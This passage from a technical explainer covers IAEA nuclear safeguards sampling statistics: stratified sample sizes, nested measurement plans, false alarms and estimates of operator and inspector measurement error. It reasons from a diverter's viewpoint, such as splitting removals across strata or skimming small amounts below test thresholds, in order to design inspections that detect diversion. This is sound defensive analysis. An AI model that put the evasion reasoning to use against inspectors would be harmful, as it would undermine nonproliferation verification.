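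| Total | 67,730 | | 994 | 1,005 |

Suppose the diverter takes 400 kg from the powder, 1,000 kg from the pellets and 100 kg from the closing scrap. The inspectors have a 45 percent chance of missing the falsified powder containers, a 14 percent chance of missing the pellets and an 81 percent chance of missing the scrap. The diverter has to escape in all three strata, and the chance of that is

0.4497 × 0.1355 × 0.8112 = 0.049

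Because the inspectors round their sample sizes up, this is slightly below 0.05, the chance of escaping detection when all 1,500 kg comes from a single stratum.

The result does not depend on the amounts in this example. Take any stratum k, with N_k items of x_k kilograms each. The formula, with M/x unrounded, sets the sample n_k so that

1 − n_k/N_k = beta^(x_k/M)

If the diverter takes an amount M_k from this stratum, they falsify M_k/x_k items. The chance that the inspectors miss all of them is the right-hand side raised to that power, or beta^(M_k/M). Multiplying the chances for all the strata adds the exponents, which sum to 1 because the amounts taken sum to M. The overall chance that the inspectors miss the diversion is therefore beta, however the diverter divides the total among the strata.

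This property makes planning much simpler, because inspectors don't have to guess which strata a diverter would prefer. In *Some Sample-Size Considerations in Material Accountancy Verification* (1981), Sanborn showed how to reduce the number of samples for more precise measurements while preserving this property.

With these sample sizes, the diverter runs about the same risk per kilogram in every stratum. An emptied powder container yields 20 kg and has a 470 in 12,000 chance, or 3.9 percent, of being in the sample. An emptied pellet container yields 5 kg at a risk of 1 percent. The risk is about 0.2 percent per kilogram in both cases, and about the same for the scrap and sludge.

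### What one weak stratum does

The proof requires the same beta in every stratum. Inspectors may find this hard to achieve if, for example, the items in one stratum are highly radioactive or stored where there is little room to work.

The IAEA manual considers a diverter who obtains 60 percent of M by falsifying items and the rest in other ways. If beta is 0.05 in every stratum, the chance that the attribute tests miss the falsified items is 0.05^0.6, or 0.17. If beta is instead 0.50 in just one stratum, and that stratum can supply the whole 60 percent, the diverter will take it all from there. The chance of a miss then rises to 0.50^0.6, or 0.66, so the detection probability falls from 83 to 34 percent.

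In the uranium fuel plant, this could happen if the inspectors checked 111 powder containers instead of 470, saving 359 of the 994 checks. The diverter would empty 45 powder containers to obtain 900 kg, at less than a quarter of the usual risk per kilogram. The other 524 checks would have no chance of detecting the diversion, and moving the saved checks to the pellets or the scrap would not help.

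### The minimax solution

Game theory leads to almost the same plan from a different starting point. The diverter chooses which items to falsify so as to maximise the chance of escape, and the inspector, who has a limited number of checks, distributes them to make that maximum as small as possible. This is a *minimax* problem. According to the IAEA manual, the solution is to divide the checks among the strata in proportion to the material in each. The total number of checks is

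n(total) = ln(beta) / ln(1 − M/T)

where T is the material in all strata together and ln is the natural logarithm. In the uranium fuel plant, T is 502,400 kg, because uranium that arrives as powder and leaves as pellets counts in both strata. The formula gives 1,002 checks, and rounding up in each stratum brings the total to 1,005. The formula for single strata gave 994.

The two methods agree this closely because one item holds only a small fraction of the goal amount. They diverge when there are few large items. For the plutonium oxide in the mixed oxide plant, the minimax formula gives about 575 checks and the IAEA formula gives 405. The extra checks are unnecessary because the proof about splitting also holds for the smaller sample.

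The IAEA manual found that once M and beta are fixed, the number of items to check in a stratum does not depend on the cost of each check. Checking fewer items in a stratum because the checks are expensive would make diversion less likely to be detected there than in other strata.

### When items hold unequal amounts

All these calculations treat the items in a stratum as if they all held the same amount of nuclear material. In practice the amounts vary, and a diverter who wants to falsify as few items as possible will start with the fullest containers.

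Suppose that half of the 360 mixed oxide containers hold 0.5 kg of plutonium and half hold 0.25 kg. The average is still 0.375 kg, so the formula gives the same sample of 46. But the diverter can now obtain 8 kg by emptying 16 of the fuller containers instead of 22 average ones. The detection probability falls from 95 to about 89 percent. The inspectors would have to check 62 containers to restore it to 95 percent with a simple random sample.

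Inspectors can do better by treating the two sizes as separate strata. The formula then gives 31 of the fuller containers and 17 of the others, or 48 in total, only two more than in the original plan. This is a practical reason to define strata carefully before calculating sample sizes.

IAEA staff have long recognised the problem. Jaech and Donoho (1989), in *Sample Sizes for Attributes Inspection When Strata are Heterogeneous*, called the assumption of equal weights generally invalid to some extent. They worked out adjusted sample sizes, first for items that cluster around a few typical weights, as in the example above, and then for more general variation. Norman, Krieger and Burr (2017), in *Consequences of non-zero item variability on the IAEA’s inspection sampling plans*, treated the content of each item as random and assumed that the operator would empty as few items as possible. In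 their model, the number of falsified items, the required sample size and the detection probability are also random, so they evaluated a plan by its expected sample size, as a measure of cost, and its expected chance of picking a falsified item.

Inspectors can also make fuller items more likely to be selected. Rivers, in *Sampling Strategies for Physical Inventories and Confirmation/Verification Measurement Programs*, suggested sampling in proportion to size as one way for US nuclear facilities to concentrate on their more important material. In the example, each draw would have an 8 in 135 chance of selecting an emptied container, whichever containers the diverter had emptied. About 50 draws would give a 95 percent chance of detection. The inspectors would not need to sort the containers into strata, but they would rely on the operator's figures to decide which were fuller.

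### A complete list and a random choice

If the operator's list omits a container, a sample drawn from that list cannot include it. Counting the items in the store will reveal an unlisted container there, but not one kept elsewhere.

The list is also harder to define for material that passes through a plant. The uranium fuel plant receives its 12,000 powder containers throughout the balance period and empties them as it goes, so inspectors cannot cover them all in one visit. The formula's figure of 470 is valid only if every container has the same chance of being selected, which is another reason for short-notice random inspections.

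Inspectors also have to choose the items at random. If they take the containers that are easiest to reach, a diverter will empty the ones at the back. If they never looked at the 60 mixed oxide containers in the least accessible corner of the store, all 22 falsified containers could be hidden there, and the detection probability would be zero whatever the sample size. The IAEA manual also advises inspectors not to trust their own ability to choose at random, because people introduce patterns without noticing. Taking every eighth container would be easy to organise, but a diverter who discovered the pattern could take material from the seven in between.

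Under the manual's method, the inspector numbers the items from 1 to N and uses random numbers to choose which ones to check. In one example, an inspector needs 48 of the 360 mixed oxide containers and reads three-digit numbers from a printed table, ignoring any above 360. Three numbers come up twice, so the inspector has to take 51 to get 48 different containers.

The manual also explains how to generate the numbers on a pocket calculator. The inspector starts with an arbitrary number such as 0.298, multiplies it by 997 and keeps only the part after the decimal point, which is 0.106. Half of that is 0.053, so the first item is number 53. Repeating the calculation with 0.106 gives item 341. These numbers are spread evenly enough for a fair sample, but an operator who knew the method and saw the inspector go first to item 53 and then to item 341 could calculate the rest. Inspectors today would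 need a generator whose next number nobody can work out from the earlier ones. The manual does warn inspectors never to use the same set of computer-generated numbers twice at one plant.

### Keeping items in place during the check

Random sampling fails if the operator learns which items were selected and can change them before the inspectors check them. On average, a sample of 46 mixed oxide containers includes about three of the 22 empty ones. If the inspectors announced their selection in the evening and began checking the next morning, the operator could refill those three overnight with material from containers outside the sample. The operator would need only about 1.1 kg of plutonium to hide the loss of 8 kg.

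The operator could also present one full container twice. If the inspectors check container 12 on Monday and container 200 on Tuesday, the operator could move container 12 overnight and relabel it as container 200.

The IAEA uses seals and cameras to prevent this. According to its glossary, they help ensure that inspectors verify each item without duplication, and inspectors can use them to isolate, or "freeze", material until they can measure it. In the mixed oxide store, this means securing all 360 containers before the operator learns which 46 the inspectors have chosen.

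## Dividing the sample between quick and precise measurements

At the uranium fuel plant, a sample of 470 containers gives inspectors a 95 percent chance of picking at least one that a diverter has emptied. But a diverter who knows that inspectors only tip the containers can instead get the same goal amount of 1,500 kg by taking 4 kg of the 20 kg in each of 375 containers. The sample would include about 15 of these falsified containers, but each would still hold 80 percent of its declared content, so an inspector tipping it would probably notice nothing.

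Inspectors don't need to send material from all 470 containers to a laboratory. A diverter who takes less from each container has to falsify more of them, so a smaller sample is enough to include one falsified container. Inspectors can therefore use a quick test on many items, a better radiation measurement on fewer and laboratory analysis on the fewest. The IAEA glossary calls this a *nested* sampling plan. It divides the total sample among two or three methods and keeps the number of the most precise measurements as low as possible.

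### How many precise measurements to add

The IAEA manual describes the quick test by a fraction, gamma, and assumes that the test always reveals a discrepancy larger than gamma times the average content x and never reveals a smaller one. For tipping, it suggests a gamma of 0.5. For an instrument that gives a reading, it suggests four times the relative standard deviation of the difference between the operator's and the inspector's values, so a standard deviation of 5 percent gives a gamma of 0.20.

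The diverter's best choice is then to take just under gamma times x from each container. This means falsifying M/(gamma × x) containers, so inspectors can use the earlier sample size formula with gamma × x in place of x:

n = N(1 − beta^(gamma × x/M)), rounded up

For the uranium powder, gamma × x is 0.20 × 20 = 4 kg, and

n = 12,000 × (1 − 0.05^(4/1500)) = 95.5

Inspectors at the plant need 96 precise measurements and 470 quick ones. A precise measurement also reveals an empty container, so the 96 containers measured precisely can count toward the 470, leaving 374 that get only the quick test.

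Inspectors who are unsure of gamma should use a high estimate. If they assume 0.20 but the quick test actually misses anything below 0.50, a diverter can take 10 kg from each of 150 containers, and 96 precise measurements have only about a 70 percent chance of including at least one of those containers.

The same formula works for three methods. The table shows a case in which inspectors at the uranium plant tip containers, measure some with a radiation detector and send samples from others to a laboratory.

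| Method | Removal it has to catch | Containers falsified | Containers to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tipping | All 20 kg | 75 | 470 |
| Radiation detector (5 percent error) | Just under 10 kg, which tipping misses | 150 | 238 |
| Laboratory analysis | Just under 4 kg, which the detector misses | 375 | 96 |

In a nested plan, 96 containers go to laboratory analysis, another 142 to the detector, and inspectors only tip the remaining 232.

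A diverter gains nothing by mixing methods of removal, just as with dividing the loss among strata. If the diverter takes half of the 1,500 kg by emptying containers and half by removing 4 kg at a time, inspectors have a 0.05^0.5, or 0.22, chance of missing each half and a 0.05 chance of missing both.

For the mixed oxide powder, the manual assumes a much better quick test, with a gamma of 0.04, and the formula gives only three precise measurements. Even taking 4 percent from all 360 containers would give a diverter only 5.4 kg of plutonium, less than the goal amount of 8 kg. The manual still recommends about three precise measurements in each stratum as a working minimum, because a single comparison provides little information.

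Inspectors use other instruments for spent fuel, which sits under several metres of water. A viewer that picks up the faint Cherenkov light around the fuel can distinguish an irradiated assembly from a dummy. A digital version can also detect some partial defects. The most detailed instrument is a scanner that maps the fuel's gamma radiation. According to the IAEA glossary, it can detect the removal of a single fuel pin.

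### Testing one item at a time

Weighing a container and analysing its contents gives a number, but inspectors can reduce it to a yes-or-no answer by asking whether it is too far from the declared value. This is a *variables test in attribute mode*. For each item they calculate the relative difference

d = (O − I)/O

where O is the operator's declared value and I is the inspector's measurement. In the version that Burr, Krieger and colleagues (2016), in *The impact of metrology study sample size on uncertainty*, describe, an item fails if d exceeds about three standard deviations. That standard deviation combines the errors of both parties. If the operator's relative error is 1 percent and the inspector's is 5 percent, it is √(0.01² + 0.05²) = 0.051, and the threshold is 0.153. A container declared at 20 kg passes if the inspector measures 17.5 kg (d = 0.125) and fails at 16.5 kg (d = 0.175).

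Dividing by the true content would be more correct, but nobody knows it. Inspectors divide by the operator's value instead because it is normally more accurate than their own.

The 1982 manual sets the threshold at four standard deviations. In one example, an instrument checks enrichment with a relative error of 2.5 percent. The threshold is then 10 percent, so a container declared at 3.25 percent enrichment fails if the reading differs from the declared value by more than 0.325 percentage points. For precise measurements of the uranium powder, the standard deviation of the difference is about 30 grams per container and the threshold is 118 grams.

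Even this test can miss small amounts taken from every container. Removing 30 grams from each of the 12,000 powder containers would yield 360 kg of uranium, about a quarter of the goal amount. If the measurement errors are independent, the chance that any of the 96 precise measurements would exceed the threshold is about one in eight. *The effectiveness of sampling plans* notes that the IAEA's plans assume item-by-item tests, and that a test on the combined differences in a stratum is better at detecting bias defects like these.

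### When a falsified item passes the test

The sample size formula covers only the selection probability. The identification probability depends on how the amount missing from an item compares with the measurement error. With a threshold of three standard deviations, an item fails 84 percent of the time if its shortfall is four standard deviations, half the time if it is three, and 16 percent of the time if it is two.

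To combine the two probabilities, Burr and colleagues add up the ways in which inspectors can miss the diversion:

P(miss) = A₀B₀ + A₁B₁ + A₂B₂ + …

Here Aᵢ is the chance that the sample contains exactly i falsified items, and Bᵢ is the chance that all i of them pass the test. B₀ is 1, because a sample without falsified items cannot reveal any. The sum runs up to n or r, whichever is smaller. Aᵢ comes from the hypergeometric distribution:

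Aᵢ = C(r, i) × C(N − r, n − i) / C(N, n)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a.

In the small store of 40 plutonium cans, where a diverter has to empty four, the formula gives a sample of 18 at the 90 percent level. Suppose the inspectors measure all 18 with a portable detector, and the relative standard deviation of the difference is 20 percent. This is poor but realistic, since the inspector's error sometimes exceeds 20 percent in the IAEA's experience. The threshold is then 60 percent of the declared content.

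If the diverter instead takes half the plutonium from each of eight cans, the sample will almost certainly include some of them. But the average relative difference for these cans is 0.5, which is below the threshold, so each has only a 31 percent chance of failing the test. For example, the sample has a 29 percent chance of containing exactly four of the eight. If the errors are independent, all four pass with probability 0.69⁴, or 0.23, so this case adds 0.29 × 0.23 = 0.07 to the chance of a miss. The nine cases, from zero to eight of these cans in the sample, add up to 0.30, so the detection probability is 70 percent.

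The table repeats the calculation for other ways of removing 8 kg, assuming that the error in kilograms is the same however much is taken from a can.

| Taken from each can | Cans falsified | Selection probability | Identification probability per can | Detection probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 4 | 92% | 98% | 91% |
| 50 percent | 8 | 99.6% | 31% | 70% |
| 40 percent | 10 | 99.9% | 16% | 53% |
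| 20 percent | 20 | Almost 100% | 2% | 19% |

The plan has a 90 percent chance of detecting a removal only if the cans involved were emptied. Analysts therefore need to calculate the detection probability for a range of removals, from a few emptied cans to many cans each missing a little material, and judge the plan by the lowest result.

These figures would be worse if the cans shared a measurement error. A bad calibration, for example, could make the detector read high all day. The half-empty cans would then tend to pass together, and checking more of them would help much less. If the whole error were shared, the detection probability for the eight half-empty cans would fall from 70 to 31 percent. Burr and colleagues included shared errors in their formula for Bᵢ, whereas earlier item-by-item calculations treated all errors as random.

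Another example in the paper has a stratum of 200 items, of which inspectors measured 30. With 10 items falsified, the item-by-item test had a 65 percent chance of detecting the loss. (One sentence in the paper assigns this figure to a different test, but the paper's conclusion and a direct calculation both indicate the item-by-item test.) With 20, 30 and 40 items falsified, the chance fell to 17, 8 and 6 percent. The measurement errors in the example were large, at about 16 percent for the difference.

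How far real inspections fall short depends on the instruments and the mix of methods. *Evaluating Safeguards Statistical Assumptions via Stochastic Simulation* describes a simulation that estimates the detection probability inspectors actually achieve in a stratum. The simulation uses typical numbers of gross, partial and bias defect measurements, with realistic errors for each, and covers diversions of up to two significant quantities.

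In the small store, inspectors can close the gap by analysing some of the 18 cans precisely. With a detector error of 5 percent, gamma is 0.2 and the manual's rule calls for precise measurements of five cans. With an error of 20 percent, gamma is 0.8 and the rule calls for 15, so a detector as imprecise as the one in the table saves the laboratory hardly any work.

### Planning around limited resources

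The nested plan assumes that inspectors can make as many measurements of each kind as the formula requires. An *optimized* plan also accounts for limits on how many they can make with each method during an inspection.

Suppose the laboratory can handle only 50 samples from the uranium powder instead of 96. If a diverter has taken 4 kg from each of 375 containers, the chance that the 50 samples include one from a falsified container is about 80 percent. The inspectors could accept that chance or improve the quick measurement. If they reduce the detector's error from 5 to 2.5 percent, gamma falls to 0.10 and the formula requires only 48 laboratory samples.

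If the detector's error comes mainly from the randomness of radioactive decay, halving it means counting for four times as long. At 5 minutes per container, 470 detector measurements take 39 hours, and at 20 minutes they take 157. Whether the extra time is worthwhile depends on whether inspector time or laboratory capacity is scarcer. A longer count would not reduce a calibration error.

Inspectors use a *two-stage* plan for items held in larger containers, such as fuel assemblies in baskets. They first choose baskets, then assemblies within them. Opening fewer baskets saves work but gives a diverter a new way to hide a diversion.

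Suppose a store has 50 baskets of 20 assemblies, each assembly contains 1 kg of plutonium, and a diverter replaces eight assemblies with dummies. The inspectors have time to check 250 assemblies, and their test always detects a dummy. They could check five assemblies in every basket or ten in half of the baskets.

| Location of the eight dummies | 5 assemblies in all 50 baskets | 10 assemblies in 25 baskets |
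|---|---|---|
| One in each of eight baskets | 90% | 91% |
| All in one basket | 95% | 50% |

If the dummies are spread out, the two plans are almost equally good. But if the dummies are all in one basket, inspectors who open half of the baskets have a 50 percent chance of missing that basket, however many assemblies they check in the others. A two-stage plan therefore has to allow for the arrangement that suits the diverter best.

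### False alarms from many separate tests

For tests that look for defective items, the IAEA manual takes the false alarm probability to be zero, on the grounds that inspectors cannot find a defect in a stratum that has none. This is reasonable for a test with no measurement error, but an instrument that has some will occasionally put a correctly declared item over the threshold.

Burr, Bonner and colleagues give a false alarm probability of about 0.003 per item for a threshold of three standard deviations in either direction in *An Overview of Statistical Methods used in Nuclear Safeguards*. Under the zero-defect rule, a single failure anywhere in the sample counts as a detection, so the chance of a false alarm grows with the number of items tested. If the inspectors test all 470 powder containers with a detector and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is about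 72 percent. With the manual's threshold of four standard deviations, it is 3 percent.

The inspectors would need a threshold of about 4.25 standard deviations to keep the probability of any false alarm in all 470 tests at 1 percent, but they would then miss more defects. A container with a shortfall of four standard deviations fails the test 84 percent of the time at a threshold of three, but only 40 percent of the time at 4.25. A high threshold therefore suits the quick test, which inspectors apply to many items and back up with better measurements. A lower threshold is more practical for the few precise measurements. With only five laboratory analyses, for instance, a threshold of three standard deviations produces a false alarm in slightly more than 1 percent of inspections.

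These calculations also assume that the inspectors know the standard deviation, when in practice they estimate it from earlier inspections. If they underestimate it, they set the threshold too low and get more false alarms than they planned. In one example from the overview, inspectors have ten pairs of measurements from each of three past inspections, and the random and systematic errors are equally large. They want a false alarm probability of 5 percent in a test for shortages only, which would normally require a threshold of 1.65 standard deviations. With that threshold, there is only a 38 percent chance that the actual false alarm probability is 5 percent or less. To be 99 percent confident of staying within the limit, they would have to raise the threshold to 2.94.

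## Making the measurement independent and estimating its error

An inspector who finds a container 10 percent short needs to know whether measurement error could explain the difference. The answer is reliable only if the inspector's measurement does not depend on the operator's and the inspector has a realistic estimate of the usual size of both parties' errors.

### What makes a measurement independent

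Operators have to commit to their declared values, for example through mailbox declarations, before they learn which items the inspectors will choose. Inspectors also have to control the sample and the instrument, since an operator may have filled a jar of powder from another container before handing it over.

The calibration must not come from the operator either. If inspectors calibrate a detector with a can that the operator says holds 2 kg of plutonium but really holds 1.8 kg, the detector will show 2 kg for every can that holds 1.8 kg.

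The IAEA template for safeguards agreements allows inspectors to watch the operator take samples and calibrate instruments, to obtain duplicate samples and to use their own equipment. The IAEA's *International Target Values for Measurement Uncertainties in Safeguarding Nuclear Materials* (2022) describes a portable laboratory called COMPUCEA. Analysts dissolve about 5 grams of material in acid at the plant and measure its uranium concentration with X-rays and its enrichment with gamma rays. They calibrate the equipment on site with certified reference material and check the calibration daily.

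Some measurements still rely partly on the operator's declaration. A gamma detector can measure the uranium in a drum of slurry by counting the radiation from uranium-235, but the inspector needs the enrichment to convert that count into total uranium. One IAEA method can use the operator's declared enrichment. If the operator declares 20 percent uranium at 0.7 percent enrichment but the drum contains 10 percent uranium at 1.4 percent, the amount of uranium-235 is the same, so the inspector could not tell from the count that half the declared uranium was missing.

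Inspectors can close this gap by calculating the enrichment themselves from the relative strength of several gamma rays, but this makes the measurement less precise. For natural uranium, the IAEA expects an uncertainty of 3.6 percent when the enrichment is known and about 8 percent when it is measured.

### Errors that both parties share

Suppose the scale at the uranium fuel plant reads half a percent too high. The operator records 20 kg of uranium for each of the 12,000 powder containers, about 100 grams too much. Over the whole stratum, the excess adds up to 1,200 kg, four-fifths of the goal amount. An inspector who borrows the scale will get the same readings, so the differences between the inspector's and operator's values will average zero however many containers the inspector weighs.

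If the true content is μ, the shared error is c, and the two parties' separate errors are e_O and e_I, then

O − I = (μ + c + e_O) − (μ + c + e_I) = e_O − e_I

If the operator's scale is off by 100 grams and the inspector uses the same scale, the error affects both measurements and cancels when they are compared. With a separate, accurate scale, the inspector would find an average difference of 100 grams. Inspectors who have to use the operator's scale can at least test it with a weight of their own.

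Sharing a sample has a similar effect. A sample never represents the whole container perfectly, and the IAEA manual calls this discrepancy *material sampling error*. If the operator and the inspector each analyse half of the same sample, this error is the same for both. For scrap with many impurities, the IAEA puts the sampling error at 10 percent, although a laboratory can determine the uranium in the sample to within 0.2 to 0.4 percent. So the two laboratories could agree closely on a sample that was 10 percent richer in uranium than the rest of the container. Splitting a sample is a good way to compare laboratories, but the inspector has to take a separate sample to check the container.

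Reference standards can also introduce an error shared by both laboratories. In one example from the manual, a plutonium standard has an assigned content of 22.12 percent, with an uncertainty of 0.04 percentage points. If both laboratories calibrate with this standard and its assigned value is 0.04 points too high, both will overstate plutonium by about 0.18 percent. In a plant that handles 800 kg of plutonium, the error would be 1.4 kg, and comparing the two laboratories' results would not reveal it. A shared error is less likely if the parties use standards from different producers or methods based on different physical principles.

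### Estimating each party's error from past pairs

Every inspection produces pairs of values for the same items, one from the operator and one from the inspector. The IAEA has collected these pairs for more than 30 years and uses them to estimate how large the errors will be at the next inspection.

In their 2016 study, Burr, Krieger and colleagues use a *multiplicative* model, in which errors grow in proportion to the amount of material. For item j in inspection i, the inspector's value is

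I_ij = μ_ij(1 + S_i + R_ij)

where μ_ij is the true content, S_i is a systematic error that affects all the inspector's measurements during that inspection, and R_ij is a random error for the single item. If a container holds 20 kg, the instrument reads 1 percent high that week and the random error is −2 percent, the inspector records 20 × (1 + 0.01 − 0.02) = 19.8 kg. The operator's values follow the same model with their own errors.

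The relative difference between the two values depends only on these errors, because the true content cancels. Its scatter within one inspection shows the combined random error, and the variation in its average between inspections shows the combined systematic error. But inspectors also need to know the operator's share of the error, partly because the uncertainty of MUF depends only on the operator's measurements.

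Each party's random error would be easy to calculate if that party measured every item twice. Inspectors seldom have repeat measurements, so they use a method that the statistician Frank Grubbs published in 1948, which needs only one measurement of each item from each party. The table shows how it works for five invented containers, whose contents are similar enough that the calculation can use kilograms instead of percentages.

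| Container | Operator (kg) | Inspector (kg) | Operator's deviation from average | Inspector's deviation from average | Product of deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19.7 | 19.5 | −0.3 | −0.3 | 0.09 |
| 2 | 19.9 | 19.9 | −0.1 | 0.1 | −0.01 |
| 3 | 20.0 | 19.4 | 0 | −0.4 | 0 |
| 4 | 20.1 | 20.3 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| 5 | 20.3 | 19.9 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.03 |
| Average or sum | 20.0 | 19.8 | | | 0.16 |

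The analyst first calculates the variance of each party's values by summing the squared deviations and dividing by four, one less than the number of containers. This gives 0.05 for the operator and 0.13 for the inspector. Each variance reflects both the true differences between containers and that party's random error.

Next, the analyst divides the sum of the products by four. The result, 0.04, is the *covariance*, which measures how far the two sets of values rise and fall together. If the parties' errors are independent, the values move together only because some containers really hold more than others. The covariance therefore estimates the variance of the true contents, and subtracting it leaves the errors:

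Operator: 0.05 − 0.04 = 0.01, a standard deviation of 0.1 kg

Inspector: 0.13 − 0.04 = 0.09, a standard deviation of 0.3 kg

This step is another reason to avoid shared instruments, because a shared random error would raise the covariance and make both parties look more accurate than they are.

The average difference of 0.2 kg can be used to estimate systematic error. Its square is 0.04. Random errors account for (0.01 + 0.09)/5 = 0.02 of this, and the remaining 0.02 estimates the sum of the operator's and inspector's systematic variances. Data from a single inspection are not enough to divide that sum between them. Bonner, Burr and colleagues (2017), in *Comprehensive Uncertainty Quantification in Nuclear Safeguards*, separate the two variances using how much each party's average changes between inspections. This works if the true average content stays about the same.

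Five pairs are far too few for a useful estimate. Grubbs also derived a formula for the precision of his estimates. If the values above were the true ones, the estimate of the operator's variance, 0.01, would have a standard error of 0.036. Inspectors would need about 200 pairs to reduce this to 0.005. The estimate is so imprecise because it is a small difference between two larger, uncertain numbers.

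The method works better when measurement errors are large compared with the differences between items. The IAEA manual applies it to 18 samples of grinder sludge, each analysed by two laboratory methods. The variances are 3.43 and 5.75 and the covariance is 1.32, so the methods have random errors of about 1.5 and 2.1 percentage points of uranium. The true differences between samples are smaller, about 1.1 points.

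With few pairs, the calculation can give a negative estimate of a variance, although a true variance cannot be negative. Burr, Krieger and colleagues show real data from uranium oxide drums, with four pairs from each of three inspections. In two of the inspections, the inspector's values tended to fall as the operator's rose, so the estimated variance of the true contents was negative. If the estimate of one party's error variance is negative, the manual's method sets it to zero and attributes all the scatter in the differences to the other party.

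Bonner and colleagues propose a method that also uses what analysts already know, for example that the operator's error is usually smaller than the inspector's. The analysts choose a plausible range for each error, simulate many inspections with values from those ranges, and keep the values whose simulated results are most like the real ones. In tests, intervals designed to contain the true error 95 percent of the time did so, but the rate fell to about 90 percent when the true errors came from a range 1.3 times wider than the analysts had assumed.

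### How many past pairs are enough

Burr, Krieger and colleagues tested how much the number of past pairs matters when inspectors plan their next sample. They simulated a stratum of 200 items, each containing about 1 kg of nuclear material. The operator's random error was 1 percent and the inspector's was 5 percent, and each party's systematic error was a tenth of its random error. In each of 100,000 runs, they generated results for past inspections, used those results to estimate the errors, and calculated the uncertainty of the D statistic, which is the average difference scaled up to the whole stratum.

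Burr and colleagues compared a record of 4 pairs, two from each of two inspections, with one of 50 pairs, ten from each of five. With 4 pairs, the estimated uncertainty varied so much between runs that they considered the record too small to be useful.

In the study's next example, inspectors would need to measure 22 items to have a 95 percent chance of detecting a loss of 8 kg, with a 5 percent chance of a false alarm. If they estimated this number from 4 past pairs, they would be off by 12.9 items, measured as a root mean squared error, an average that gives large misses more weight. With the five larger records in the study, including the one with 50 pairs, the error was between 6.3 and 8.0 items.

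A small misjudgment can cause misses of this size. If the inspectors thought their own random error was 4 percent instead of 5, they would measure only 15 items, and at 6 percent they would measure 31.

Inspectors need pairs from more inspections to estimate systematic error better, because more pairs from the same few inspections do not help much. Fifty pairs from five inspections contain only five examples of systematic error. In simulations of such a record, Bonner and colleagues found that the estimate of the operator's systematic error had a relative uncertainty of about 50 percent. For the operator's random error, it was between 8 and 37 percent, depending on the shape of the error distribution.

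### Performance values and International Target Values

*Performance values* are error estimates for a particular kind of material and measurement, based on past pairs of operator and inspector measurements. They describe what operators and inspectors have achieved, so a new plant has no such record. A poor record also does not show what an operator could have achieved with more care.

The *International Target Values* fill this gap. They are the random and systematic errors that a typical plant laboratory, or an inspector with a portable instrument, should be able to achieve under normal working conditions. The IAEA describes them as a goal and a reference, not a legal requirement. European safeguards specialists drew up the first list in 1979, and the IAEA issued its first international set in 1993.

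For the 2022 edition, IAEA analysts calculated initial values from the worldwide database of pairs, and outside experts reviewed those values. Where there were too few pairs, the experts could supply provisional values based on technical judgment. The table shows some of the results, as percentages of the measured value.

| Measurement | Random error | Systematic error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
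| Weighing up to 20 kg on an electronic balance | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Uranium content of a pure compound, by laboratory weighing | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| Enrichment of low enriched uranium, by mass spectrometer | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.14 |
| Enrichment of low enriched uranium oxide, by portable low-resolution gamma detector | 3 | 2 | 3.6 |
| Plutonium in a can of oxide, by neutron counter | 1 | 0.5 | 1.1 |
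| Plutonium in mixed oxide with less than 10 percent plutonium, by neutron counter | 4 | 1.5 | 4.3 |
| Plutonium in a waste drum, by neutron counter | 10 | 5 | 11.2 |

The laboratory values leave out the error from taking the sample. For uranium oxide powder, that error is 0.2 percent, more than the errors from weighing and analysis combined. Better sampling would therefore improve an operator's figures for powder more than a better balance would.

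During the 2010 review, some experts asked why the list gave two kinds of error instead of a single total. The IAEA's evaluators explained that they need both to calculate the uncertainty of a sum. Suppose inspectors use the neutron counter listed in the sixth row to measure all 360 containers of mixed oxide powder, which hold 135 kg of plutonium. The random errors contribute about 0.3 kg to the uncertainty of the total, while the systematic error contributes 2 kg. An analyst who had only the combined figure of 4.3 percent and treated it as random would estimate the uncertainty of the total at 0.3 kg.

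Experts used to revise the values about every ten years. According to *International Target Values* (Krzysztoszek, Berlizov and colleagues, 2024), a network of more than 100 experts now reviews them continuously instead.

### When the operator's own record widens the limits

Inspectors judge an operator's declarations against limits they calculate partly from the same operator's earlier declarations. An operator who measures badly, or who has falsified items for years, can widen those limits.

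Poor measurement by the operator weakens precise tests the most. If the operator and the inspector both have an error of 0.2 percent, a threshold of three standard deviations is 0.85 percent, or 170 grams for a 20 kg container. If the operator's error grows to 1 percent, the threshold rises to 3.1 percent, or about 610 grams. If the inspector instead uses a portable detector with an error of 5 percent, the same change raises the threshold only from 15.0 to 15.3 percent.

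The template for safeguards agreements offers some protection, because it requires the operator's measurement system to meet the latest international standards or match them in quality. Inspectors can compare the operator's performance with the target values. The IAEA manual also advises them not to accept an operator's stated uncertainty without question, since experience at similar plants shows what is reasonable. Inspectors could also calculate the threshold from the target value whenever the operator's record is worse. This would produce more false alarms at a badly run plant, but the operator could reduce them by measuring better.

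Past falsification is harder to handle because the usual methods assume there has been none. In their overview of safeguards statistics, Burr and colleagues assume unfalsified records when they model the differences, and Bonner and colleagues intend Grubbs' method for pairs that show no evidence of falsification.

Suppose the combined error is really 5 percent, so the threshold should be 15 percent, but the operator has for years removed a tenth of the material from one container in five. The past differences will have a standard deviation of 6.4 percent. If inspectors take this for measurement error, they will set the threshold at 19.2 percent, and the chance that a short container fails the test will fall from 16 to 3 percent.

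Grubbs' method would wrongly attribute the extra scatter to the inspector's instrument, making it appear less accurate than it is. The operator's declared values do not reflect the removals, so the removals add variation only to the inspector's readings and do not raise the covariance between the two sets of values. If a detector seems much less accurate at one plant than at others with similar material, inspectors have a reason to look more closely at that plant's items.

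A larger error than expected does not prove falsification. For the uranium-235 in drums of uranium oxide, the overview reports random errors of 2 to 4 percent from past pairs, while calculations from the physics of the detector gave no more than about 1 percent. Differences in container wall thickness can cause part of such a gap. Inspectors can measure the walls or send samples from the same drums to a laboratory to see whether the gap disappears.

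Analysts can also remove extreme differences before estimating the errors, as IAEA analysts did when calculating target values for an X-ray method. This prevents a few emptied containers from widening the limits, but containers that are 10 percent short would mostly remain in the data.

If an operator removes the same 1 percent from every container, the average difference between the declared and measured values shifts, but the differences scatter no more than before, so the limits do not widen. If an analyst mistakes this steady shift for a calibration bias and subtracts it, the evidence of the removal disappears.

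## Testing for small falsifications spread over many items

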